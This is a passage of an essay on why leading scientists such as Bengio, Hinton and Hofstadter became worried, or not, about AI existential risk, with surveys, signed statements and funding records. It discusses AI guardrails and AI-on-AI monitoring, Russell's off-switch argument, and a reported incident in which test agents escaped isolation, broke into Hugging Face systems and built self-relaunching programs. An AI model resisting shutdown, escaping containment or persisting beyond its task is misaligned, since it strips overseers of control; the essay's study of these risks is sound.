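Suppose a company's AI agent is about to run a clean-up script, and the Scientist AI has to estimate the chance of serious damage. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the script deletes only temporary files, in which case the chance of damage is 0.1%. The other, at 10%, is that the script also reaches the backups, in which case the chance is 50%. The weighted estimate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5%, so a company that blocks anything above 1% would block the script. A system that used only the most probable theory would have estimated 0.1% and let the script run.

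The training data can be mostly the text that companies use now, with labels added. Most of it is labeled as something someone said, and a much smaller part, such as mathematical proofs and scientific measurements, is labeled as fact. The model has to explain why people made their statements. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief, so repetition alone doesn't make the model treat a claim as true. Developers can then ask it what is true, whereas a chatbot produces what some person might say.

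Wiblin compared such a system to a weather model, which predicts rain but has no preference about whether it rains. Russell and Bengio both use uncertainty to make machines safe. Russell's machine acts, and accepts correction because it is uncertain what people want, whereas Bengio's is uncertain how the world works and only makes predictions. Bengio's predictor would first be used as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an ordinary AI agent's next action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

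### "The world wants agents"

The obvious objection is that companies and customers want AI that does things, so somebody will turn the predictor into an agent. They could easily do this by asking the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, taking that action, and repeating.

By April 2026 Bengio had stopped resisting this and proposed to do it himself. His newer design uses the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and bases the agent's behaviour on those estimates. He believes that modified training can give this agent the same mathematical guarantee as the predictor, a vanishingly small probability that it does harm of its own accord. He told Wiblin that about eight months of work on the mathematics had made him much more optimistic, but he had not yet published it. He was preparing a paper on the version without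 agency. The guarantee's usefulness will depend on the conditions under which it holds.

Turning a predictor into an agent also makes the predictor's errors matter more, because an agent that searches for the best-scoring plan will tend to find plans that were scored wrongly. If the predictor rates one in 1,000 harmful plans as safe, and the agent considers 100,000 harmful plans, about 100 of them will pass. Bengio's predictor also gives a confidence level for each estimate, so the agent could reject plans where confidence is low. This helps only if the confidence levels stay accurate for plans unlike anything in the training data.

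Other critics think ordinary agents would outcompete Bengio's system. One reader commented under the interview that an army whose AI advises soldiers where to aim will lose to an army whose AI holds the gun, and that businesses would face the same problem. Bengio answers that his system might be the more capable one, because a model that has learned cause and effect should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this, since AI companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio replied that they hadn't seen the mathematics and were too busy competing to try a different approach. That is plausible, but only an experiment can settle whether his system would be more capable. LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop the idea, has so far been funded largely by philanthropy. It plans to train small models with his method and the usual one on the same data and compare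 them. It will also adapt existing models to behave more like a Scientist AI, which is quicker but loses the guarantee.

The work may still come too late. Bengio replies that he doesn't see a better path, and that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is too high for him to do nothing. This is a good reason to fund the research, but it isn't evidence that the research will succeed.

Even if the guardrail works, it won't protect anyone from a person who removes it. Bengio told Wiblin that he thinks a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is even more likely than accidental loss of control, partly because he now sees a way to prevent the latter. He had already worried about concentrated power in 2018, when he still dismissed superintelligence, so this is partly an old concern applied to more powerful AI. He wants a coalition of countries, initially democracies, to agree to develop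 advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. His most urgent request to companies was to stop designing the next generation of AI with AI they can't trust. By October 2026 he was urging safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies.

### A different kind of independence

Bengio's case is the weakest of the three if independence means never having met the movement or its ideas. He doesn't call himself an effective altruist, but he took a large grant from the movement's main funder in 2017. According to a comment on that grant, Krueger was then working with 80,000 Hours to bring people into AI safety. Russell, whose book Bengio says he needed, drew openly on Bostrom.

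But his case is also the best test of what such contact can achieve. Between 2015 and 2022 he heard the argument from a persistent student, at a conference and in a book, and he received a grant, yet he carried on with his research much as before. If exposure and money were enough to make a leading scientist afraid, they should have worked on him years earlier. He judged the argument for himself, setting it aside for reasons he stated publicly and accepting it when AI systems did what he had said they couldn't.

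Having heard the argument years earlier probably helped Bengio change his mind faster. He went from hunting for ChatGPT's mistakes to signing a call for a pause in about four months, which is quick for someone who had to question the value of his life's work. A scientist who had never heard of the control problem might have spent those months impressed by the chatbot without considering the danger. Without effective altruism, Bengio would still have had Krueger, who was already worried when he arrived, and Russell, who was convinced before the movement funded his centre. Without Bostrom, Bengio could have taken much longer, since Krueger thinks researchers discussed the danger in 2014 and 2015 only because *Superintelligence* had annoyed them and they wanted to defend themselves.

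## Comparing cases: other scientists who became worried and those who did not

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, had known the argument for AI catastrophe for more than twenty years when he said publicly, in June 2023, that AI's progress terrified him. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), about minds and self-reference, led many of its readers into AI research. In 2000 he organised a symposium at Stanford on whether robots would replace humanity, whose speakers included Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy. He later spoke at the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute helped to run. For most of his career he wasn't worried, because he thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away.

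In a podcast interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter explained what had changed his mind. When he began programming, around 1960, one typing error could ruin a program, and he saw AI as the art of making rigid systems act as if they were fluid. Then programs beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate, and began to give intelligible answers to difficult questions. Part of him now expected machines to eclipse people within 5 years, and part of him within 20. He said he thought about it "practically all the time, every single day".

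The transcript Kim published in *Doug Hofstadter* gives more of Hofstadter's reasoning. In the mid-1960s he wrote a program that strung random words into grammatical sentences, and he decided that the sentences meant nothing because the words didn't track anything in the world. ChatGPT's words mostly do, so by his own test he had to accept that they had meaning, and that ChatGPT had some ideas, some thinking and some degree of consciousness. He knew it still made absurd mistakes, such as offering him a proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n is 1. Like Bengio, he judged the new systems by a standard he had set long before they existed.

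Hofstadter was afraid well before 2023. In 2014 he told about 20 Google engineers that he was terrified. His main fear then was that human creativity would turn out to be easy to mechanise. Even in 2023 he talked more about machines eclipsing people than about machines seizing control, though he called it "certainly conceivable" that they would destroy humanity. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning soon afterwards about a more immediate danger, in which he called it a deep mistake to treat systems that have learned only from text as reliable authorities about the world.

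### Converts who had help

Judea Pearl of UCLA, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning about probability and causes, says in an endorsement printed at the front of Russell's *Human Compatible* that the book made him "a convert" to concern about controlling superintelligent machines. He adds that Russell, "unlike outside alarmists and futurists", is a leading authority on AI. Pearl had evidently heard other people's warnings and discounted them. A few lines of praise don't show how worried he was, but they suggest that it mattered to him who was making the argument. Pearl and Bengio both needed Russell to persuade them, so they became worried partly by the same route.

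Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, was chief scientist of OpenAI when he started its Superalignment team in July 2023. The company promised the team a fifth of its computing power, and Sutskever hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years, before superintelligence arrived. He told Toronto Life that he wanted to "imprint" a lasting desire to serve people on a superintelligent machine, and that he felt success was possible. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the company Safe Superintelligence.

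Sutskever isn't a good example of a scientist who became worried independently of EA. Amodei and Christiano had run OpenAI's early safety work, and Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, sat on its board from 2017 to 2021. So Sutskever worked among people with EA ties for years before he started the Superalignment team. That doesn't prove they persuaded him, since he had also spent a decade watching neural networks improve faster than almost anyone expected.

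David Duvenaud moved into AI safety around 2021, before ChatGPT and well before Hinton resigned. He told Toronto Life that he feared for his own career and his students', in case people took him for "some sort of end-of-the-world street-corner guy". He was pleased when thousands of researchers signed open letters in early 2023, but found that critics still dismissed them as weird nerds. He later worked at Anthropic for a time, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper with Krueger and others on how people could gradually lose influence to AI. If a tenured professor hesitated, some people without tenure probably said nothing, and a count of worried scientists based on the public record would miss them.

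Hinton's resignation made it easier for other scientists to speak about their worries. Jeff Clune, who called it a thunderclap, joined Hinton and Bengio in their October 2023 appeal for more spending on safety. Scientists who first spoke up after May 2023 may have been following Hinton, even if they had no link to effective altruism.

John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton, signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in March 2023, before Hinton went public with his fears, so he can't have been following him. After winning the prize, Hopfield said that, as a physicist, he was unnerved by a technology whose limits he didn't understand. Andrew Barto, who shared a Turing Award with Sutton for their work on reinforcement learning, is a more doubtful case. In March 2025 he criticised companies for releasing AI to millions of people without proper safeguards,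 but someone could object to that as bad engineering practice without expecting a catastrophe.

Krueger entered AI research largely because he feared human extinction, and he believes he was the second person to do so for that reason. Since he was already worried, he shouldn't count as a convert, and his case can't show that doing AI research makes people worried.

Christiano doesn't count as a new convert either, because he had written for the rationalist community for years and was worried long before 2026. In September of that year Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that spread very widely. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His statement is evidence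 that someone who knows the systems well thinks the danger has become urgent.

### LeCun: why would anyone leave out the brakes?

Yann LeCun did postdoctoral research with Hinton and shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article in Scientific American arguing that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Evolution gave people that drive, they wrote, and a machine will have it only if somebody builds it in. The article started an argument online, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces.

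Russell replied with a toy version of his off-switch argument, in which a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee does best by disabling a person who might switch it off.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off, and a 5% chance that trying to prevent this will go wrong and stop the robot from getting the coffee. The robot succeeds 99% of the time if it leaves the person alone and 95% of the time if it interferes, so Zador's objection holds in this case. But a more capable robot might fail only 0.1% of the time when it interferes, which would make interfering the better plan. The risk of retaliation is therefore less of a deterrent for more capable robots.

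LeCun said he understood Russell's point but thought it applied only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it a goal with no safeguards. He compared it to warning that cars without brakes would kill people: "Yes, but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He also said the robot's interest in surviving would disappear once it had delivered the coffee, which is true of a single errand but not of an open-ended job such as running a company.

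As a last resort, LeCun proposed building a second machine solely to stop the first. He expected the second to win every time if both had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Bengio doubted that AI could reliably supervise AI. In his experience, networks that evaluate other networks tend to be biased, and training a network hard against a fixed evaluator doesn't work.

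LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun, who worked there, pointed out that the company had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks several years earlier, which showed that people can correct a bad objective. Russell answered that Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, so competent engineers evidently do make this mistake. Both are right about Facebook, but the larger argument depends on whether people could still change the objective of a machine that had a reason to stop them.

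Bengio summed up the disagreement as one about acceptable risk. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the objectives right, while Russell wouldn't be. Bengio liked Russell's idea of making machines uncertain about what people want, but said such powerful machines were "not for tomorrow". LeCun thought that debating them before anyone had at least the beginnings of a design was like arguing about the sex of angels. Both men considered the problem remote in 2019. ChatGPT later changed Bengio's mind about that, but not LeCun's.

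LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs. In October 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the year's incidents with AI agents didn't concern him either. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He also called effective altruism "super toxic" and said it made its adherents in AI companies paranoid.

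One of those incidents bears on his argument. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on a task that required them to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages, according to The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026). About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and built programs that relaunched themselves when someone deleted them. The self-relaunching programs could be evidence of a survival subgoal of the kind Russell predicted, or they could be imitation, since human hackers use the same technique and the agents' task was hacking.

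LeCun's explanation of the incident weakens his older argument. In 2019 he assumed developers wouldn't be stupid enough to leave out the brakes, but in 2026 he said that many AI companies didn't understand cybersecurity. He can still argue that they will learn from their failures, as aircraft makers did after early jetliners lost their wings, but this works only as long as every failure is small enough to survive and learn from.

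LeCun expects that to remain the case. At an event in Seoul on 12 October, he said that AI improves gradually and in different fields, so no machine will suddenly appear with the power to rule people. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) also reports him saying that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. These are large exceptions, because breaking into computers or building better AI would require those skills.

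He also proposes a different kind of system. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI must, "by construction", pursue the goals people give it and obey its guardrails. If this worked, it would be far safer than training a model and hoping it behaves well. But people would still have to write the guardrails, and Russell's objection was that they can't list everything they care about.

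### Ng, Mitchell and Jordan

Andrew Ng helped to start the AI laboratory Google Brain and had worked with Russell on inverse reinforcement learning. In June 2023, after Hinton and Bengio had signed the statement on extinction, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected them but didn't understand how AI could lead to extinction. He promised to ask people who thought it could, and he talked to Hinton that month. In late October he told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks in order to shut down competition. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely. VentureBeat reported that LeCun wouldn't use the word "lying" and thought some technology leaders were sincerely worried, but wrong.

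That December Ng told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century was about one in 10 million. Russell has said that people would reasonably accept a risk of one in 100 million a year, which adds up to about one in a million over a century. Ng's figure is a tenth of that. If Ng were right, Russell's standard would allow AI development to continue, so the two disagree about how large the danger is rather than how much danger is tolerable.

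In September 2026 Ng called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry was again stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, found that the posts that followed Coxon's resignation looked like imitation rather than a coordinated campaign. Ng's explanation also doesn't cover scientists like Hofstadter, who had nothing to gain from regulation.

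Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wrote her doctoral thesis under Hofstadter and was in the room when he told Google's engineers that he was terrified. She and LeCun took the sceptical side in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Von Wendt (2023), who admits to being heavily biased towards Bengio's side, notes in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the sceptics disagreed with each other. LeCun thought superintelligence was possible and that people would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought AI had no will of its own and would remain below human level for a long time.

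In March 2026 Melanie Mitchell told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she worried "quite a bit" about AI, but her worry was that people would trust it too much, cede control to it and let it do their thinking. She objects to describing AI systems as devious or scheming, and thinks science fiction has primed people to take extreme scenarios too seriously. She had already argued that training data explains the reports of chatbots pursuing hidden agendas, according to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*. Her explanation is a good reason not to infer human motives from a chatbot's behaviour, but an agent that learned deception from human writing can still deceive people.

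In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) describes how AI systems can excel at one problem and fail at a similar one. She quotes Sutskever as saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". So Sutskever, who headed a team preparing for superintelligence, and Mitchell, one of the leading sceptics of superintelligence, agree about a basic weakness of current systems. People who accept this weakness can still disagree about how soon someone will fix it.

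Michael I. Jordan, a Berkeley colleague of Russell's who taught both Ng and Bengio, attributes the fear to the company people keep. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that the people who worry are often naive 25-year-olds in Silicon Valley, many of them not really engineers, who sit around discussing grand science-fiction ideas. That description doesn't fit Hinton, who was 75 when he left Google, or Pearl, who was past 80 when he read Russell's book, though it may fit some employees of AI companies and perhaps part of the wave that followed Coxon's resignation.

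### What separates them

| Scientist | Main reason for worrying or not | How they knew the argument | Where they worked at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Russell's book, 2019 | Had heard futurists and "alarmists" | University |
| Hofstadter | Afraid by 2014; chatbots made it urgent | Futurist conferences from 2000 | University |
| Sutskever | Expected superintelligence within years | Colleagues at OpenAI | OpenAI, then his own company |
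| Duvenaud | People handing over decisions to AI | Worried colleagues in Toronto | University |
| LeCun | Developers will build in safeguards | Argued with Russell in 2019 | Meta, then his own company |
| Ng | Sees no way AI could cause extinction | 2009 AAAI panel; Hinton in 2023 | His own AI businesses |
| Mitchell | AI lacks human-like understanding and a will | Hofstadter in 2014; Bengio in 2023 | Research institute |

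Employers don't seem to have determined what these scientists believed, although an employer can keep a worried person quiet, as Duvenaud feared the job market might. LeCun said much the same before and after he left Meta, though he still has a company to promote. Mitchell has no AI company to protect, and Sutskever warned about superintelligence while helping to run a company that was trying to build it.

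The sceptics also knew the arguments. Russell explained his to LeCun in detail, and Ng sat on the 2009 panel that considered an intelligence explosion. Hearing the case again changes few minds. Before the Toronto debate, 92% of the audience said they were willing to change their view, but the share who thought AI posed an existential threat fell only from 67% to 64%. Even that change is uncertain, because the voting system broke down and people had to vote by email afterwards.

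Expected timing better explains who became worried. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter had all told themselves that human-level AI was far away, and all became alarmed, or more alarmed, when they stopped believing it. Mitchell still expected it to take a long time when she debated Bengio. But timing alone can't explain why LeCun was not worried, since he accepted in 2023 that superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future. He also accepts that machines can develop subgoals, though he thinks these are much weaker than built-in drives. He differs from Russell mainly in trusting developers to notice a bad objective and correct it in time.

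Contact with effective altruists and people close to them doesn't neatly separate the worried scientists from the sceptics either. Among the worried, Sutskever had the closest contact, as he shared an employer with several people close to the movement. Pearl, as far as is known, came to worry through a book by another professor. Some sceptics had plenty of contact too. LeCun went to the same Asilomar conference as Bengio in 2017, and Ng had worked with Dario Amodei before Anthropic existed.

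## Surveys and signed statements: how far concern extends beyond a few names

The scientists in the last four sections attract attention because they are eminent and hold strong views. Finding out how common their worry is requires asking researchers whom journalists haven't interviewed about it.

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed a survey to almost everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and offered them $50 to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 people who saw this question was 5%. The mean was 16%, because a minority gave very high figures.

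Hinton's estimate of 10–20% is therefore higher than the typical researcher's, but between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on which of three versions of the question they saw. Some insiders are more worried. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade. The main AI Impacts question had no time limit.

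These are still the usual figures for the profession. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models and compared their answers with those from 2023. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and this may be the survey of 1,580 researchers that Alexander cites.

### What changed between 2016 and 2023

AI Impacts had run similar surveys in 2016, with researchers from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and in 2022.

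| Year | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | Even odds of AI beating people at every task by | Want society to give safety research more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 | Just under half |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 | 70% |

Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hinton left Google and thousands of people signed open letters about AI. Researchers brought their forecast of human-level AI forward by 13 years, but their mean answer to the extinction question rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. AI Impacts invited researchers from more venues in 2023, but researchers from the original two venues gave much the same answers as the rest.

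So the typical researcher did not react to ChatGPT as Hinton and Bengio did, and the publicity of 2023 doesn't seem to have frightened the profession. The median was already 5% in 2016, the year Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority. This counts against the idea that the movement's large grants created the concern, though Bostrom could still have influenced researchers, since *Superintelligence* had come out two years earlier.

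Demand for safety research grew, mostly between 2016 and 2022, but either the growth of EA or progress in AI could explain that. AI Impacts also defined safety research broadly enough to include making algorithms easier to interpret. In 2023 it asked a narrower question that summarised Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives. About 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

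AI Impacts also asked respondents about a version of Good's intelligence explosion argument, in which AI that does nearly all research speeds up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent thought the argument about as likely to be right as wrong. The AAAI panel of 2009 had been far more sceptical, though its members were different people answering different questions. Even so, by 2016 the idea was evidently no longer fringe.

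### Objections to the question

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI who sat on the 2009 panel, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. Not every researcher accepts that, and Dietterich thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

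His objection applies to the question about extremely bad outcomes, which included that assumption. But respondents gave slightly higher figures on the three extinction questions, which didn't include it, so the assumption can't explain the results.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He complained that AI Impacts had asked about extinction without saying how extinction would happen. This is a more serious problem, because without a mechanism to think about, a respondent can only turn a general feeling into a number.

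Such numbers depend heavily on how the question is worded. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on an EA forum, describes a 2023 study that asked about human extinction by 2100 in two ways. The median was 5% among people who gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, among those who gave odds of "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

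Grace and colleagues discuss the same study, and reply that its respondents were college graduates and that AI researchers' training in numbers might protect them from so large an effect. They found that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. This suggests that reflection doesn't usually bring the estimate close to zero, although people may also have thought about the subject because they were already worried. The 5% is a poor measure of the risk, but it is better evidence that many researchers wouldn't dismiss the possibility, since anyone who thought it absurd could have entered zero.

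Critics also objected that Open Philanthropy had paid for the 2023 survey. William MacAskill and Alexander Berger, the Open Philanthropy executive who had interviewed Russell in 2014, are thanked in the acknowledgements. Katja Grace, the lead researcher, told Scientific American that the complaint that she and her colleagues were effective altruists was "probably hard to head off". She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. Her reply doesn't show that the wording was fair, but readers can judge the survey because AI Impacts published its questions and preregistered its analysis.

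### The people who did not reply

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited never answered. Suppose that 15% reply and 38% of them are seriously concerned, meaning that they give at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Suppose also that only 5% of the others share that concern. The true figure for the profession is then

$$0.15\times 38\% + 0.85\times 5\% \approx 10\%.$$

AI Impacts had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, so the real response rate was 15.05%. The answer is still 10%, about a quarter of the published 38%. If nonrespondents were half as likely to be concerned as respondents, the figure would be 22%.

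About 1,000 published AI researchers told AI Impacts that there was at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if everyone who didn't respond disagreed with them, they would still make up between 5% and 6% of all the people AI Impacts reached.

To look for bias, Grace and colleagues compared the public profiles of 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and researchers in industry were 61% as likely. This fits a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who ignored her own invitation. She told Scientific American that junior people and people keen to be heard were more likely to answer.

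A worried professor and an unworried one can have the same number of citations, so comparing people's careers doesn't show whether their opinions match. The invitation is more reassuring, because it described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the $50 payment gave people without strong opinions a reason to reply. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of machines smarter than people.

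People drawn to an event by its topic can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at an event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a very similar question before it started.

### When people outside the movement ask

A science and technology studies team at University College London ran a larger, unpaid survey in June and July 2024. It asked researchers with recent AI papers on a preprint server an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that only 3.4% of answers were about existential risk, which ranked sixteenth. Another 4.0% were about alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

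*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam's summary for the research programme Responsible AI UK, goes too far in answering that the survey "suggests not". A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction but that criminals are certain to misuse AI could reasonably name misuse instead. The answers were also spread over some fifty categories, so even the most common worry attracted only about one researcher in nine. The UCL finding that few researchers put extinction first is consistent with the AI Impacts finding that many give it some weight.

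The two teams also dispute each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking experts for a probability hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of describing the risk. In *FAQ*, a defence of her own survey, Grace replies that UCL's method was worse in most relevant ways and puts its response rate at 4%. The UCL team reports 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. Grace's figure is based on the 4,260 people (4.3%) whose answers the team used, which makes it the fairer one to compare with her own survey's 15%.

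The UCL team was outside EA but not neutral. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cites team member Jack Stilgoe for the complaint that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room".

Three other surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise also came from outside the movement:

- Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public.
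- The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts. They were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.
- Among 475 members of AAAI, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing human-level AI.

These results show that AI researchers take the risks of their field seriously when asked by people with no link to EA. The results can't confirm the 5% figure, because they concern risk in general rather than extinction.

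### Does unfamiliarity explain the doubters?

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines what separates worried experts from the rest. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. ERA, a Cambridge fellowship that began as the Existential Risk Alliance, funded the work, and most of the safety researchers in his sample were its fellows.

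About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers were only 9% of the sample, so leaving them out would lower this figure to about 75% at worst. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Many evidently meant that the subject deserves attention, not that they were afraid.

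Field found two groups among the respondents. One saw AI as a tool that people could always turn off, and the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The first group knew less of the safety literature. Only 21% of all respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Russell's point about the off switch. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

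Field's own data support this explanation only weakly. The correlation between knowing that term and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also have led people to the literature. Field also ran a test in which each respondent read one short text: an argument by Russell, an extract from Joy's essay, a dramatic forecast of superintelligence, or an ordinary news story about AI. Respondents found Russell's argument the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed their opinions. LeCun and Ng know the argument well and reject it, which fits that result better than Field's explanation.

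### What people signed

The main public statements differ in what they asked for and in who organised them.

| Date | Organiser and main sources of money | Request | Leading scientists who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute; Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and then Elon Musk | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, LeCun, Dietterich |
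| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute; by then mainly a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Bengio, Russell, Hopfield |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety; Open Philanthropy | Treating the risk of extinction as a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Sutskever |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute; still mainly Buterin's gift | A ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and public support | Hinton, Bengio, Russell and, from China, Andrew Yao |

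The 2015 letter is poor evidence of fear. It was mild enough for LeCun to sign, and Bengio kept dismissing runaway AI for years afterwards. According to Häggström, more than 33,000 people signed the pause letter, but people could sign it without fearing extinction, as Ramón Brena did. Hinton, who was still at Google, didn't sign it.

The May 2023 statement is much better evidence, because its single sentence names extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody who thought the idea absurd could sign it in good faith. More than 500 people joined Hinton in signing, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But the statement gives no probability, so people could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

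Krueger told Canada's parliament that he initiated this statement. His worry dates from before EA had a name, so the idea for the statement may not have depended on the movement. But the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that collected the signatures, had received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

Someone who refuses to sign may still see danger. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, objected to the statement soon after it appeared. Three of the four worked at Mila, Bengio's institute. The paper argued that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive until machines could run the whole supply chain. It added that reaching that point would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene.

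They accepted that extinction was possible and that some research on it was worthwhile, but they objected to calling it a global priority because governments and researchers have limited attention. They also noted that leading researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias and surveillance, had signed neither of the 2023 texts. Häggström responds to the worry about attention by citing two early studies. In one, attention to these everyday harms seems to have grown after the publicity of spring 2023. In the other, people who had read about the larger risks became more willing to support action on the everyday ones.

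Signed statements have a weakness that surveys don't, because nobody publishes how many people declined to sign. The lists also overlap. Bengio and Russell signed all four texts and Hinton signed three, and in October 2026 Hinton and Bengio also signed the appeal for containment standards. The five lists therefore contain far fewer independent opinions than signatures. They also show that the three men went from asking for more research to asking for a ban.

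People in or near effective altruism paid for the best-known survey, chose to ask about extinction and helped to collect the most important set of signatures. When the UCL team let researchers choose their own subject, few mentioned extinction, so without the movement far fewer people would probably know that the concern existed. But the movement can't be the source of most of the answers. The median answer was the same in 2016 and 2023, and respondents who took their first degree in Asia, where the movement has less of a presence, gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who took theirs in Europe or North America.

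## Funding and staffing records: what the concerned scientists built and who paid

Russell, Bengio and Hinton have all found money for work on AI risk since they became worried about it. Donors tied to effective altruism gave much of that money, though their share varies widely between projects.

### Russell's centre at Berkeley

On 29 August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), or CHAI, announced that Open Philanthropy was giving $5,555,550 over five years to launch it at Berkeley under Russell. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described the grant as the centre's main funding. At an average of $1.1 million a year, it would cover more than half of the $1.5–2 million Russell expected to spend in the first year, but only about a sixth of the roughly $7 million a year he expected to spend eventually.

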